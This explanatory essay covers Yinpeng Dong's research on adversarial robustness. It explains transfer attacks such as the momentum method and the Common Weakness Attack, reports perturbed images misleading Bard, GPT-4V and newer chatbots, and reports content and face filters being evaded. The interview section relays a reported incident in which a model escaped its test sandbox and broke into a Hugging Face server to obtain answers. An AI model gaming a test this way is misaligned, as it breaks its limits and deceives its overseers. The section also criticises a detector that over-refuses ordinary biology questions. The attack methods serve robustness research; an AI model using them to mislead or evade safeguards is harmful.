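# Yinpeng Dong's views on the robustness and safety of large language and multimodal models

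## Who Yinpeng Dong is and how his concerns changed from 2017 to 2026

Yinpeng Dong (董胤蓬) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who studies how machine-learning models fail when deliberately attacked. According to his Tsinghua staff page, *Yinpeng DONG*, he earned both his degrees at the university, a bachelor's in computer science in 2017 and a doctorate under Jun Zhu in 2022, then stayed in the same department as a postdoctoral researcher. In February 2025 he became an assistant professor at Tsinghua's College of AI, where he is also assistant to the dean.

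Dong became known for attacks on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" to a picture. Since 2023 he has worked increasingly on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and on multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which accept images as well as text. He argues that these large models learn statistically from data, as the smaller ones did, and so should not be expected to be free of the old weaknesses. Nearly all of his papers have co-authors, and a student or colleague is the first author on many recent ones, so his own opinions are easier to identify in talks and interviews, especially a long interview with a Chinese technology outlet in July 2026.

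### Adversarial examples and transfer

A computer stores each pixel of a photograph as three numbers between 0 and 255. An attacker can change each number by a few steps so that a classifier that correctly labelled a photograph of a cat now labels it "bus", though a person still sees the same cat. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They limit the change with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may move. A budget of 16/255 allows 16 steps, about 6 per cent of the range. At that size a careful viewer can sometimes make out a faint texture.

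Random noise of the same size hardly ever has this effect. The attacker has to choose the direction in which each pixel moves, and does so using the gradient of the classifier's loss function. The loss J(x, y) is large when the model does badly on an image x whose correct label is y. Its gradient with respect to the image, ∇J(x, y), lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value went up a little. The attacker leaves the model alone and changes the image so that the loss rises, whereas training uses gradients to change the model so that the loss falls.

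In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy gave an influential explanation of why such small changes matter so much, which a toy calculation can illustrate. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. With weights of size 0.001 and a budget of 16/255, the directed change raises the score by about 17. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.03. Real networks are not weighted sums, so this is only a sketch, but it shows how much an attacker gains from having very many inputs to change.

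Calculating the gradient requires access to the model's internals. Researchers call a model that offers this access a white-box model. A commercial chatbot is a black-box model because an attacker can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Attackers usually get around this by preparing the image on a surrogate, an open model that does a similar job, and then sending it to the black-box model. If the image fools that model too, the attack has transferred.

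Attacks can transfer between models because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on some of the same features. Transfer often fails because an attack may exploit quirks specific to the surrogate model. In much of his early work, Dong looked for perturbations that exploit what models have in common.

### The 2017 competition and the momentum method

Researchers at Google Brain organised a competition on this problem for NeurIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. It had one track for non-targeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as a success, one for targeted attacks, where the attacker must produce a particular wrong label, and one for defences. The organisers ran the attacks against other teams' defences, so entrants could not tune an attack to a known opponent. Dong reports on his personal website that his team, with Fangzhou Liao and Tianyu Pang,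 won all three tracks.

Their attack is the momentum iterative method, which Dong, Liao, Pang and colleagues published in 2018 as *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* at CVPR, a major computer-vision conference. It improves on two simpler attacks. The fast gradient sign method spends the whole budget in one step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The iterative version takes T small steps of size α = ε/T and recalculates the gradient after each one. This makes the attack much stronger against the surrogate, but it tends to transfer to other models less well than the single-step attack. Each recalculation adapts the image further to that particular surrogate, so the surrogate can end up misclassifying an image that other models classify correctly. This is similar to overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely and does poorly on new data.

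The momentum method keeps a running total of the gradients from earlier steps and follows the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The attack starts from the original image, with g₀ = 0. The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step. With μ = 0 the formula reduces to the plain iterative attack, and with μ = 1 it adds up all the gradients with equal weight. The formula divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, written as double bars with a small 1, so that one unusually large gradient doesn't outweigh the rest.

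If a pixel's normalised gradient over four steps is 0.5, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.1, the plain iterative attack, which uses only the current sign, moves the pixel up, down, up and down, back to where it began. With μ = 1, the running total is 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, which is always positive, so the pixel moves up four full steps.

A gradient that keeps changing sign probably reflects small local bumps in the surrogate's loss, while one that keeps its sign over several steps follows a broader slope. Separately trained models are more likely to share broad slopes than bumps. This explanation is plausible but has only experimental support. On photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled images, the momentum attack and the plain iterative attack both fooled the surrogate almost every time, but the momentum attack succeeded roughly twice as often against networks that had not been used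 to create the attack.

Models that had been trained on adversarial examples to resist them, a method called adversarial training, were considerably harder to fool. Dong and colleagues then prepared the attack on several surrogates at once. They combined the models' raw output scores before calculating the loss, which forces the perturbation to work on all of them, and this version fooled adversarially trained models much more often. Dong returned to the idea of attacking a group of models to find their shared weakness in his work on chatbots five years later.

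For the defence track, the team built a filter that cleans an image before it reaches the classifier. Liao and colleagues trained the filter to restore the classifier's internal response to the clean image rather than the more obvious target, the original pixels. A filter trained to restore pixels always leaves a little noise behind, and that noise grows as it passes through the classifier's layers. So the same small group was building both attacks and defences from the start.

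Tsinghua University counts more than 3,600 citations of the momentum paper and says that testing platforms from Google, OpenAI and IBM include the method as a benchmark.

### The July 2026 interview

DeepTech published *对话清华董胤蓬* ("In conversation with Tsinghua's Dong Yinpeng") on 24 July 2026. Dong had just returned from ICML, a large machine-learning conference, where he had spoken at a workshop on alignment.

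By his own account, Dong came to the subject almost by accident, when he heard about adversarial examples in a group meeting around the end of 2016, shortly before he began his doctorate. The examples showed that neural networks and people differ systematically, at a time when people tended to assume that the networks, with their loosely brain-like connections, worked somewhat as people do. He says that his group was curious about how artificial and human intelligence differ and did not think of it as a security problem at the time. His papers from 2017 and 2019 fit this recollection, since they include work on making neural networks interpretable.

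He also rejects the interviewer's suggestion that the field was unpopular, saying that an unpopular field is one people know about and avoid, and nobody knew about this one. That is slightly exaggerated, since Szegedy and colleagues had described the effect in 2013, and by 2017 enough people were working on it to hold a competition. But probably few people outside machine learning had heard of it.

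#### Why large models should share the old weakness

Dong's most important argument in the interview concerns his group's attack on commercial multimodal chatbots in about September 2023. Many people were then discussing emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear once a model is large enough, and Dong's group wanted to know whether robustness was one of them. They had just finished a new transfer method, the Common Weakness Attack, and applied it directly to the commercial systems, where it worked within a few days.

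Dong says that he expected this. In his view, a large model is still a statistical learner that models the probability distribution of its data, in principle no different from a small network, so he saw no reason to assume that it must be much more robust. He recalls that others were surprised, and that researchers at Berkeley wrote to ask how his group had done it because they could not get similar results. He adds that OpenAI later used the group's attack methods to test the robustness of its o1 reasoning model.

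The argument gives a reason not to assume that a larger model will be robust. It does not show that scale cannot help or explain why noise prepared on one model should fool a quite different one, so Dong needs the experiments for that.

Sources also disagree about which method worked on which systems. DeepTech and Tsinghua University both credit Dong with the first successful attack on commercial multimodal models "such as GPT-4o and Gemini", in the university's wording. The university links this to the momentum method, while Dong credits the Common Weakness Attack and dates it to September 2023. Google announced Gemini in December 2023 and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so neither can have been the original target. The group's 2023 paper is about Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, so "first" is best read as a claim about Bard and other models of that time.

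#### Images and text

DeepTech asked Dong whether images and text pose the same safety problem. He thinks the underlying cause is very similar. Both inputs come from a space with very many dimensions, and the model turns them into a prediction through a long series of basic operations. An image classifier predicts a label, and a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Some disturbances in the input space will throw the prediction far off.

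Attackers find them differently in images and in text. Pixel values are close to continuous, so an attacker can follow a gradient with standard optimisation tools. Tokens are discrete, with no word a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the attacker has to search through substitutions or use rules of thumb. Dong adds that it is also harder to say what counts as a small change in text. Researchers can measure a change to an image by its pixels, but swapping one word may preserve a sentence's meaning or reverse it, so they need a further measure of how much the text has changed.

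This second difference probably matters more than Dong suggests. Many attacks on chatbots are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak can be several paragraphs of role-play, and the attacker does not need to hide it. The work on images rests on the idea of an imperceptible change, which has little to do with attacks of that kind. The common cause that Dong describes may still apply, but a good defence against small perturbations would not necessarily stop jailbreaks.

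#### Safety against capability

Safety alignment trains a model to decline harmful requests while remaining useful. Dong says its great difficulty is the "alignment tax", meaning that more of this training may make a model safer but somewhat reduces its general performance. To address this, his group developed STAIR, a method that has the model reason about a request before deciding whether to answer. OpenAI's o1 inspired the method in late 2024. Dong argues that some dangerous questions are hard even for people to recognise without taking time to think. He reports that STAIR eases the alignment tax very effectively, but concedes that it is slower than deciding immediately. He considers the delay acceptable if everyone will use reasoning models anyway.

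He is less satisfied with how Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, handled the same trade-off. Its model Fable 5 came out in June 2026, went offline amid a dispute over a jailbreak technique, and returned after 19 days. When a detector flags a question on a sensitive subject, the system automatically falls back to a lower level of capability. Dong calls this a compromise with very obvious limitations. The detector flags many ordinary questions about AI algorithms or biology. This is an example of over-refusal, in which a system rejects harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Some methods also get past the detector, and the model still produces unsafe output.

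Dong gives no figures for either failing. A stricter detector would let fewer attacks through but block more biology students. More broadly, he argues that safety and capability are very hard to separate in commercial models, since the same knowledge serves both. He sees bringing out what models can do, up to artificial general intelligence and perhaps beyond, as the final goal of the field, and he does not conclude that developers should hold capability back, even though the risks grow along with it.

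#### Frontier risk and loss of control

At ICML, Dong spoke about frontier risk, his term for new dangers that emerge once models pass a certain level of ability. His group concentrates on loss of control, by which he means a state where neither people nor safeguards such as monitoring systems can control what a model does, and recovery would be hard. He wants to find out what conditions would lead to this, which abilities a model would need, and whether anyone would notice. He also wants to test whether a model that detects monitoring will try to escape it.

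DeepTech introduces the talk as a warning that the biggest safety problem is widening from people using AI for attacks to AI learning to deceive people. Dong's own answers are more restrained. He says today's frontier models show no sign of a complete loss of control, but there may be early phenomena that deserve study, and he names deception and the beginnings of self-awareness. He does not say what would count as self-awareness in a model or how to measure it, which leaves that part of the programme rather vague. Deception is easier to test, and his group has built a benchmark for it.

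Dong is similarly sober about a recent incident. On 22 July OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal evaluation, one of its models had broken out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which the company was testing it. The model then broke into a production server of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Dong calls the episode reward hacking, which means that a model finds an unintended way to score well, whereas DeepTech's headline describes it as AI starting to attack of its own accord. On his account, the model was trying to complete a cybersecurity test, treated the sandbox and the access controls as obstacles, and went around them without authorisation. This explanation does not require the model to be hostile, but it is hardly reassuring, because it means that a model with an ordinary task and a poor sense of limits broke into another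 company's server.

He also sees a source of risk in AI that develops itself, the topic he heard most about around the conference. He wants to know whether new dangers will emerge if model training becomes automatic.

### From image noise to loss of control

Dong divides his research into four periods. The publication list on his website, which runs to November 2025, mostly fits this division, although he kept publishing on the older subjects long after he started on the newer ones.

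From 2017 to about 2020 he worked on basic theory and algorithms for generating adversarial examples efficiently, defending against them and measuring robustness. This work included the momentum method and ARES, a 2020 robustness benchmark. From 2020 to 2022, when in his view the field had largely worked out which approaches were right, he turned to physical systems, mainly face recognition and self-driving cars. The move was gradual. He and his colleagues published an attack on face recognition in 2019, several papers on driving in 2023, and work on physical patches that fool face recognition as late as 2025.

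Large models became dominant from 2022 and 2023. Dong says the main worry in 2023 and 2024 was the content of a model's output, meaning whether it was harmful, matched what people expected, and agreed with society's "correct values". The Bard study dates from 2023, and a jailbreak paper and the trustworthiness benchmark MultiTrust followed in 2024. In an April 2025 talk about the *STAIR* method, Dong (2025) proposed moving models from fast, instinctive responses to slower, more deliberate ones.

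Since 2025 he has given priority to agents, which are systems that use tools and act in a real environment. A chatbot's bad answer causes harm only if someone reads it and acts on it, whereas an agent's mistake may be impossible to undo. DeceptionBench, the benchmark for deception, came out in 2025, but no title on the list up to that November mentions tool-using agents, so the interview is the main evidence for this shift.

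The stakes in Dong's work have changed a great deal since 2017, when a misread photograph was a scientific curiosity. By 2026 he was asking whether people could permanently lose control of a model. His way of working has changed much less. He still looks for the failure first and then builds the defence, and he still doesn't assume that a more capable model is more robust.

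## Attacks on commercial chatbots

Google's chatbot Bard began to accept images in the summer of 2023, and that September Dong's group tried to make it misdescribe them. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* that slightly altered photographs misled Bard and three rival systems. Bard is no longer available, but the study is still the main evidence for Dong's view that large models share the weaknesses of small ones. Other researchers have since run similar attacks on much newer models.

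### The inheritance argument

The two main parts of an MLLM are usually a vision encoder and a language model. The encoder turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar pictures get similar lists. The language model then writes its answer from the embedding and the user's question. The encoder is a neural network much like the classifiers Dong attacked in 2017, and developers often start from a ready-made one such as CLIP, which anyone can download.

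Dong and colleagues argue that the MLLM therefore inherits the encoder's fragility. Suppose a small perturbation moves a panda image's embedding to where those of women's faces normally lie. The language model typically receives only the embedding and can't check it against the image, so a better language model may describe the wrong thing more fluently. Dong and his co-authors add that images are easier to attack than text, a point he repeated in the 2026 interview.

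This is a good reason to expect attacks on Bard to work, but they could still fail. Outsiders can't see Bard's encoder, so they can exploit its fragility only if attacks developed on other models transfer to it. The language model, or a filter around it, might also detect a problem and decline to answer.

### How the attack works without access to Bard

The group took three public vision encoders as surrogates and searched for an altered image x whose embeddings lie as far as possible from those of the original, x₀:

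maximise Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x₀)‖², subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

Here fᵢ(x) is surrogate i's embedding of the image. The sum adds the squared distances between the new and old embeddings. If an encoder used only two numbers and the attack moved an image's embedding from (3, 1) to (0, 5), the squared distance would be 9 + 16 = 25. The condition on the right is the perturbation budget.

The formula doesn't involve Bard, so the attackers only need to upload the finished picture. It pushes the embedding away from "castle" but not toward any particular wrong answer, which probably explains why the errors look so arbitrary. Bard described a stone castle as two men, and an ostrich crossing a dirt road as a family out walking.

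To solve the problem, the group combined the Common Weakness Attack with a method that varies the image's frequencies during the search. The Common Weakness Attack favours perturbations that still work if a surrogate changes slightly and that lie close to a good solution for every surrogate. The aim is the same as the momentum method's.

Dong and colleagues write that disrupting Bard's embeddings will "inevitably" affect its text. That is a little too strong, since an embedding can move in a direction that doesn't affect the language model's output. Only the experiment can show how often the text goes wrong.

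### What happened to Bard and its rivals

The group randomly chose 100 photographs from the image set of the 2017 competition and allowed a perturbation of 16/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot got the main object wrong, not if it merely got a colour or number wrong or invented a background detail. Bard rejected one of the unaltered photographs and described the rest correctly.

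The embedding attack succeeded on 22 of the 100 images. The group then sent the same altered images to Microsoft's Bing Chat and Baidu's ERNIE Bot, and in October to OpenAI's GPT-4V. The table shows 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published counts.

| System | Misdescribed | Rejected | 95% interval for misdescribed | Misdescribed, as a share of images answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
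| Bard | 22% | 5% | 15–31% | 23% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% | 18–35% | 37% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% | 36–55% | 45% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% | 78–91% | 86% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that Bard was the most robust of the four chatbots. Its results were clearly better than those of GPT-4V and ERNIE Bot, but hardly distinguishable from those of Bing Chat, whose interval overlaps almost entirely with Bard's. The comparison with Bing Chat depends largely on how one counts rejections. Bing Chat rejected 30 pictures because it detected noise in them, which is a reasonable response to a tampered image but of little use to someone who wants a description. Among the pictures it did answer, it was wrong more often than Bard.

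The intervals account only for chance in which 100 photographs the group drew. Bard's results could have been different a month later, after an update. A determined attacker could also succeed more than 22 per cent of the time by preparing new versions of a picture until one worked.

The group also tested how much each surrogate contributed, using only 20 images. Attacks built on a single encoder fooled Bard on none or one of them, attacks on a pair fooled it on two or three, and attacks on all three fooled it on four. This trend is consistent with Dong's earlier work on attacking several models at once, but using all three encoders fooled Bard on only one more image than the best pair did. The 95 per cent confidence interval for four out of 20 is roughly 8 to 42 per cent, so the test is too small to show how much the third encoder adds.

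#### Why the embedding attack did better

The group's second attack used three complete open MLLMs as surrogates and altered the image until those models were likely to produce a chosen false sentence. The group targeted a specific false sentence because a picture has many correct descriptions, and making one less likely might only lead a model to give another. This text-description attack succeeded on 10 of the 100 images, compared with 22 for the embedding attack. If the two attacks were equally effective, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so the difference is probably real.

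Dong and colleagues suggest that vision encoders resemble one another, whereas Bard's language model was probably much larger than the open ones and quite different from them. An attack aimed at the encoder alone relies on the part that the systems have in common. This explanation fits the inheritance argument well because it places the shared weakness in the encoder. The successful pictures also misled Bard when the group reworded the request, which fits the argument too, since rewording shouldn't help much if the fault lies in how the system processes the picture.

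But part of the gap may come from the attacks' different goals. One only had to push the embedding away from its correct value, while the other had to steer the model towards a particular sentence, which is usually harder.

Changing the encoder while keeping the language model the same is a cleaner test of inheritance. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of LLaVA, an open MLLM. Under attack, the ordinary version averaged 1.0 across four tests of image description and question answering, while a version with an encoder trained to resist perturbations averaged 20.1. This is better evidence for inheritance than anything in the Bard study, because it shows that a more robust encoder makes the whole system more robust. A third version, with much heavier adversarial training of both the encoder and the full model, reached 61.5, so making other parts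 of the model more robust may also help.

### Bard's two filters

Bard refused to describe pictures of people and pictures it classed as toxic, meaning violent, bloody or pornographic. Dong and colleagues tested both filters and concluded that attackers could "easily" evade them.

When perturbations were added to 100 toxic images, 36 got past Bard's toxicity filter, and Bard then described what they showed.

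The face filter held up much better:

| Photographs | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, 1024 × 1024 pixels | 4% | 7% |
| LFW, 250 × 250 pixels | 8% | 38% |

At the budget used in the rest of the study, the filter stopped at least 92 per cent of faces. Only small photographs with twice the perturbation (32/255) got through in large numbers, and noise at that level is often visible. The group doesn't report how often the filter misses unaltered faces. Any face detector misses a few, so some of the 4 per cent might have got through without the attack.

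"Sometimes evaded" would describe the face results better than "easily". "Easily" is defensible if an attacker needs only one success. If each of ten different photographs had an independent 8 per cent chance of getting past the filter, at least one would do so 57 per cent of the time. That might be enough to show that the filter can be evaded, but it is less useful to someone who wants Bard to describe one particular person, since a photograph that fails once may well keep failing.

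### Did OpenAI use this work to test o1?

Dong's claim that OpenAI tested o1 with his group's methods also appears on his Tsinghua University profile. OpenAI would most likely have reported such tests in the system card, the safety document it published with o1 in December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), but none of the card's 38 references is to a paper by Dong. Its safety tests with images measure whether o1 refuses harmful requests that come with a picture, not whether small perturbations can make it misread one.

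The claim is still true in substance. A month later, OpenAI researchers Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used the altered pictures from the Bard study to test a version of o1 that accepts images. They reported the test in a research paper, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, rather than in the safety assessment for the model's release.

Zaremba and colleagues tested whether a model becomes harder to fool when it reasons for longer. They asked the model to pick the right label from a list and varied how much computation it spent on reasoning. More reasoning helped only a little. According to McDonald and colleagues, the attack's success rate fell from 46 per cent to 39 per cent at the highest level shown.

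These pictures were more than a year old, and the Tsinghua group had prepared them on surrogate models unrelated to o1. They still misled o1 about 45 per cent of the time, similar to the rate for GPT-4V. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since GPT-4V wrote a free description while o1 chose a label, and a model will get some labels wrong even on clean pictures. But they give no sign that a much more capable model had overcome the problem, which is what Dong's argument predicts.

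The same experiments gave different results on text. In many of the tasks Zaremba and colleagues tried, such as an arithmetic problem with hostile instructions inserted, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. They did not train the models against these attacks. So a new capability can make a model somewhat more robust, and Dong's remark that a large model is in principle no different from a small one needs qualifying. A plausible reason why images are the exception is that a model that misreads a picture still reasons from that misreading, however long it reasons.

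### Newer models

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and two colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) attacked six commercial and open models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They deliberately used an old, simple method to show how little an attacker needs. As in the Bard study, they prepared the images on public encoders without access to the target models. They usually used a perturbation budget of 8/255, half that of the Bard study, and pulled each image's embedding towards a chosen target instead of just pushing it away from the original.

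In one test, they altered eight photographs of famous historical events so that their embeddings matched the words "fake news", then asked each model five times whether each picture was genuine. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5 per cent of its answers, GPT-5.4 in 67.5 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in 100 per cent.

These percentages are hard to interpret. The pictures really had been altered, so a model that answers "this looks altered" may have noticed the noise, as Bing Chat did in 2023, without misreading the scene. Eight images is also a very small sample, even if the question is repeated many times.

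Two other tests avoid this problem. When the researchers altered a photograph of a $50 watch so that its embedding resembled a Rolex's, every model they tested recommended it over a $440 watch they had all preferred before. The researchers also altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to match a prenatal supplement. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models said in all five attempts that it was safe to take during pregnancy. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. Each test used a single altered picture, and the drug picture needed a budget of 32/255, so the results show that such errors happen but not how common they are.

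The largest test used photographs of ten public figures, each altered to resemble each of the other nine. Across four models, the attack hid the true identity in 84 to 96 per cent of the 90 cases, but made the model name the intended person in only 22 to 54 per cent. This gap supports the suspicion that Dong's text-description attack did worse partly because it aimed at a particular answer. The test left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they decline to identify people in pictures. That policy protects them from this attack but is not evidence of how well they interpret images.

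Content filters did no better than in 2023. Zhang and colleagues altered ten explicit photographs in ten ways each. Three image generators refused all the originals but accepted 70 to 100 per cent of the altered versions, depending on the model and the kind of target.

The rates are mostly higher than Bard's 22 per cent, but that doesn't mean models have become weaker, because the Zurich researchers chose suitable pictures and targets by hand, while Dong's group drew its photographs at random. The attack failed on every model when the researchers altered the photograph in a screenshot of a news article but not the words, which models read well. A long answer can also reveal the attack. Grok, for example, recommended a worn-out pair of unbranded shoes but called them Air Jordans.

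The basic finding of the Bard study still held after nearly three years of rapid progress, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to keep holding. They doubt that even a defence that stopped 95 per cent of attempts would be enough, because attackers can test their pictures privately before using them.

### Jailbreaks and the cost of breaking a safeguard

A model can misread an image while still following its safety training, but in a jailbreak it reads the request correctly and violates that training. Zhang and colleagues point out that perturbations that cause misreading transfer consistently between models, whereas images designed to cause a jailbreak transfer unreliably. They attribute the consistent transfer to low-level visual features that different models share. This supports the argument that chatbots inherit weaknesses from their vision encoders, but only for errors of perception. In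 2023 Dong and colleagues expected image inputs to make attacks on safety alignment a more severe problem, but a weakness inherited from the encoder does not by itself give an outsider a dependable way to carry out such attacks.

Dong has also worked directly on jailbreaks, co-authoring papers at the computer-security conference USENIX Security in 2024 and the language-processing conference ACL in 2025. These papers concern how safety alignment fails, which is a separate question from whether a model interprets images correctly.

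The broadest evidence on that question comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with access to many companies' systems. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute said its testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system they had tested. This agrees with Dong's view that commercial safeguards can be broken. But the effort required rose sharply between two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got answers about biological misuse from the first model, while the same task took more than seven hours and a new attack for the second. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

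Safeguards were therefore still "brittle" in 2025 in the sense that a skilled team could get through them, as in 2023. But a fortyfold increase in the expert time needed is a real improvement if the concern is how many people could do so, and how quickly. That figure comes from two models and one kind of request, and working time is a rough measure, as Xander Davies of the institute conceded in a talk that month.

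Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, attributes the improvement to money and effort spent on safeguards, such as separate classifiers that monitor conversations for harmful content, rather than to more intelligent models. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted attack, though more capable models did slightly better on average. This evidence covers text as well as images and is probably the best independent support for Dong's claim that robustness does not simply emerge with scale.

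Chatbots are protected mainly against the kinds of misuse that companies have worked to prevent. Davies reports that jailbreaking one model for biological misuse took about five hours, while jailbreaking it for other harmful requests took about ten minutes.

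## Benchmarks of robustness, trustworthiness and deception

A chatbot's resistance to jailbreaking depends on what the attacker asks of it, so no single number describes its robustness. Dong and colleagues made much the same point about image classifiers in 2019. They have since built benchmarks (standard sets of tests for comparing models) for multimodal chatbots, video generators and deception. Their case for systematic testing is strongest for classifiers and weakens as the behaviour being tested becomes harder to define.

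### Why one attack at one strength can mislead

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks against 16 image classifiers, 14 of which had some defence. The paper appeared at CVPR in 2020, and researchers usually call the benchmark ARES, after its software. Dong and his co-authors complained that most researchers tested a defence against only a few attacks and reported its accuracy at a single perturbation budget.

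Their results on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, show what this can hide. With a budget of 8/255, four of the classifiers still labelled these percentages of images correctly:

| Classifier | Iterative attack prepared on another model | NES, which estimates the gradient from output scores | Iterative attack with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
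| PGD-AT (adversarial training) | 70.2 | 65.5 | 48.3 |
| TRADES (adversarial training) | 72.2 | 66.7 | 56.8 |
| RSE (random noise inside the network) | 60.0 | 79.7 | 23.5 |

Under the transfer attack alone, an undefended network appears as robust as an adversarially trained one. The surrogate was adversarially trained and probably had too little in common with the undefended network for the attack to transfer. Under NES alone, RSE appears to be the best defence by a wide margin, because its noise makes the output scores fluctuate and NES can't estimate a reliable gradient. An attacker with full access can average out the noise, which reduces RSE's accuracy to less than half that of either adversarially trained model.

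Measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack as well as the choice of attack, so ARES plots accuracy against the perturbation budget. For each image, it searches for the smallest budget at which the attack works. Accuracy at a given budget is the share of images that need a larger one. Suppose five images need budgets of 2, 4, 9, 12 and 30 (out of 255) to fool model A, and 6, 7, 7, 20 and 22 to fool model B. At a budget of 8, A gets three right and B gets two. At 16, A gets one right and B still gets two, so which model ranks higher depends on the budget tested.

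This happened with the two adversarially trained models. TRADES was more accurate than PGD-AT at a budget of 0.05 of the pixel range (about 13/255) and less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). The example is a sound argument for curves, but it has limited practical importance because the iterative attack already fooled TRADES on more than half the images at a budget below 0.05, and a change of 0.15 is usually easy to see.

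A second curve plots accuracy against the attacker's effort, measured in iterations or in queries to the model. Two defences may both fall to zero accuracy, but one that lasts 100 iterations is harder to break than one that lasts ten. The 22 per cent error rate for Bard gives only a single point on such curves, because it comes from one attack at one budget.

Nicholas Carlini and others recommended the budget curve in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), months before Dong and colleagues used it in ARES. ARES drew such curves for many attacks and defences under the same conditions, at a time when few researchers did. According to *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020), 12 of 22 robustness papers at three leading conferences gave results for only one budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still treats the curve as the main tool for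 evaluating robustness.

Even a full curve shows only how a model fares against the attacks that someone has tried. A better attack can lower it.

### MultiTrust: 32 tests of multimodal models

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiTrust*, extended systematic testing to models that accept images and text. Dong was one of the two project leaders. The benchmark has 32 tasks with about 23,000 image–text pairs, and the group ran it on 21 models, four proprietary and 17 open. It divides trustworthiness into five aspects:

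- Truthfulness means getting facts right, including when a picture or question is misleading.
- Safety covers toxic output and resistance to jailbreaks.
- Robustness covers unusual kinds of image or text as well as adversarial examples.
- Fairness concerns stereotypes and biased preferences.
- Privacy means recognising personal information and not giving it away.

The group usually scored questions with a fixed answer by accuracy. For open-ended replies, it used GPT-4, a trained classifier or keyword matching to decide, for instance, whether the model had refused. On a sample of replies, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with human scores. The group converted all results to a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged them within ten sub-aspects, two for each aspect.

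#### The gap between proprietary and open models

GPT-4V and Claude 3 scored highest. They refused to describe 69.5 per cent of pornographic, violent or similar images on average, while most open models refused none. Putting a harmful request into a picture, with no clever wording, jailbroke the open models InternLM-XC2 and LLaVA-1.5 in 71 and 80 per cent of attempts. Some open models had nearly caught up on general tests of ability by then, so the group attributes the gap in trustworthiness to alignment work and safety filters. General capability and trustworthiness were still correlated across the models, with a coefficient of 0.60.

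Being proprietary is a poor explanation for the leaders' higher scores, though. In *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) expanded the benchmark to 30 models under the name MultiTrust-X. Four GPT and Claude models led with overall scores from 72.8 to 78.3, and the best existing open model, Phi-3.5-Vision, scored 66.3. But the other three proprietary models all scored below Phi-3.5-Vision, and one of them, Gemini 1.0 Pro, scored 59.6, below four more open models. Microsoft had put Phi through extensive safety alignment before releasing it, so its score fits the group's explanation better than it fits a divide between proprietary and open models.

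#### What a picture does to behaviour learned in text

Besides the dangers that come from pictures themselves, the group wanted to know whether adding a picture changes how a model handles a task that needs only text. One of the privacy tasks shows the effect clearly. The prompt says that passwords are private and must not be revealed, lists invented passwords for several people, and then asks for one of them. There are 100 such prompts, covering ten kinds of private information. The group gave each model the text alone, then the same text with an irrelevant picture (noise, a block of colour or an ordinary photograph), and then with a relevant one, which showed either the word "password" or all the private details. The scores are percentages of refusals:

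| Model | Text only | Irrelevant picture | Relevant picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.0 | 25.7 | 1.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | 100.0 | 66.8 | 24.0 |

The picture is irrelevant to the task, yet refusals fall steeply when it is added. The same happened with more than ten of the 21 models. GPT-4V instead refused more often, going from 59 per cent of the time on text alone to more than 90 per cent with irrelevant pictures. Adding a picture therefore makes a model's behaviour less predictable, and in this task it made behaviour worse more often than better.

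LLaVA-NeXT's score for the task is 26.1, the average of its three figures. The benchmark averages this with two other tests of privacy leakage. In one, which asks models to read personal details from photographs on social media, LLaVA-NeXT refused about 40.5 per cent of requests. Its published leakage score of 55.5 implies that it refused almost every request in the other test, which asks for a celebrity's contact details. The model therefore has a middling score even though it gives away nearly any password when a relevant picture is present.

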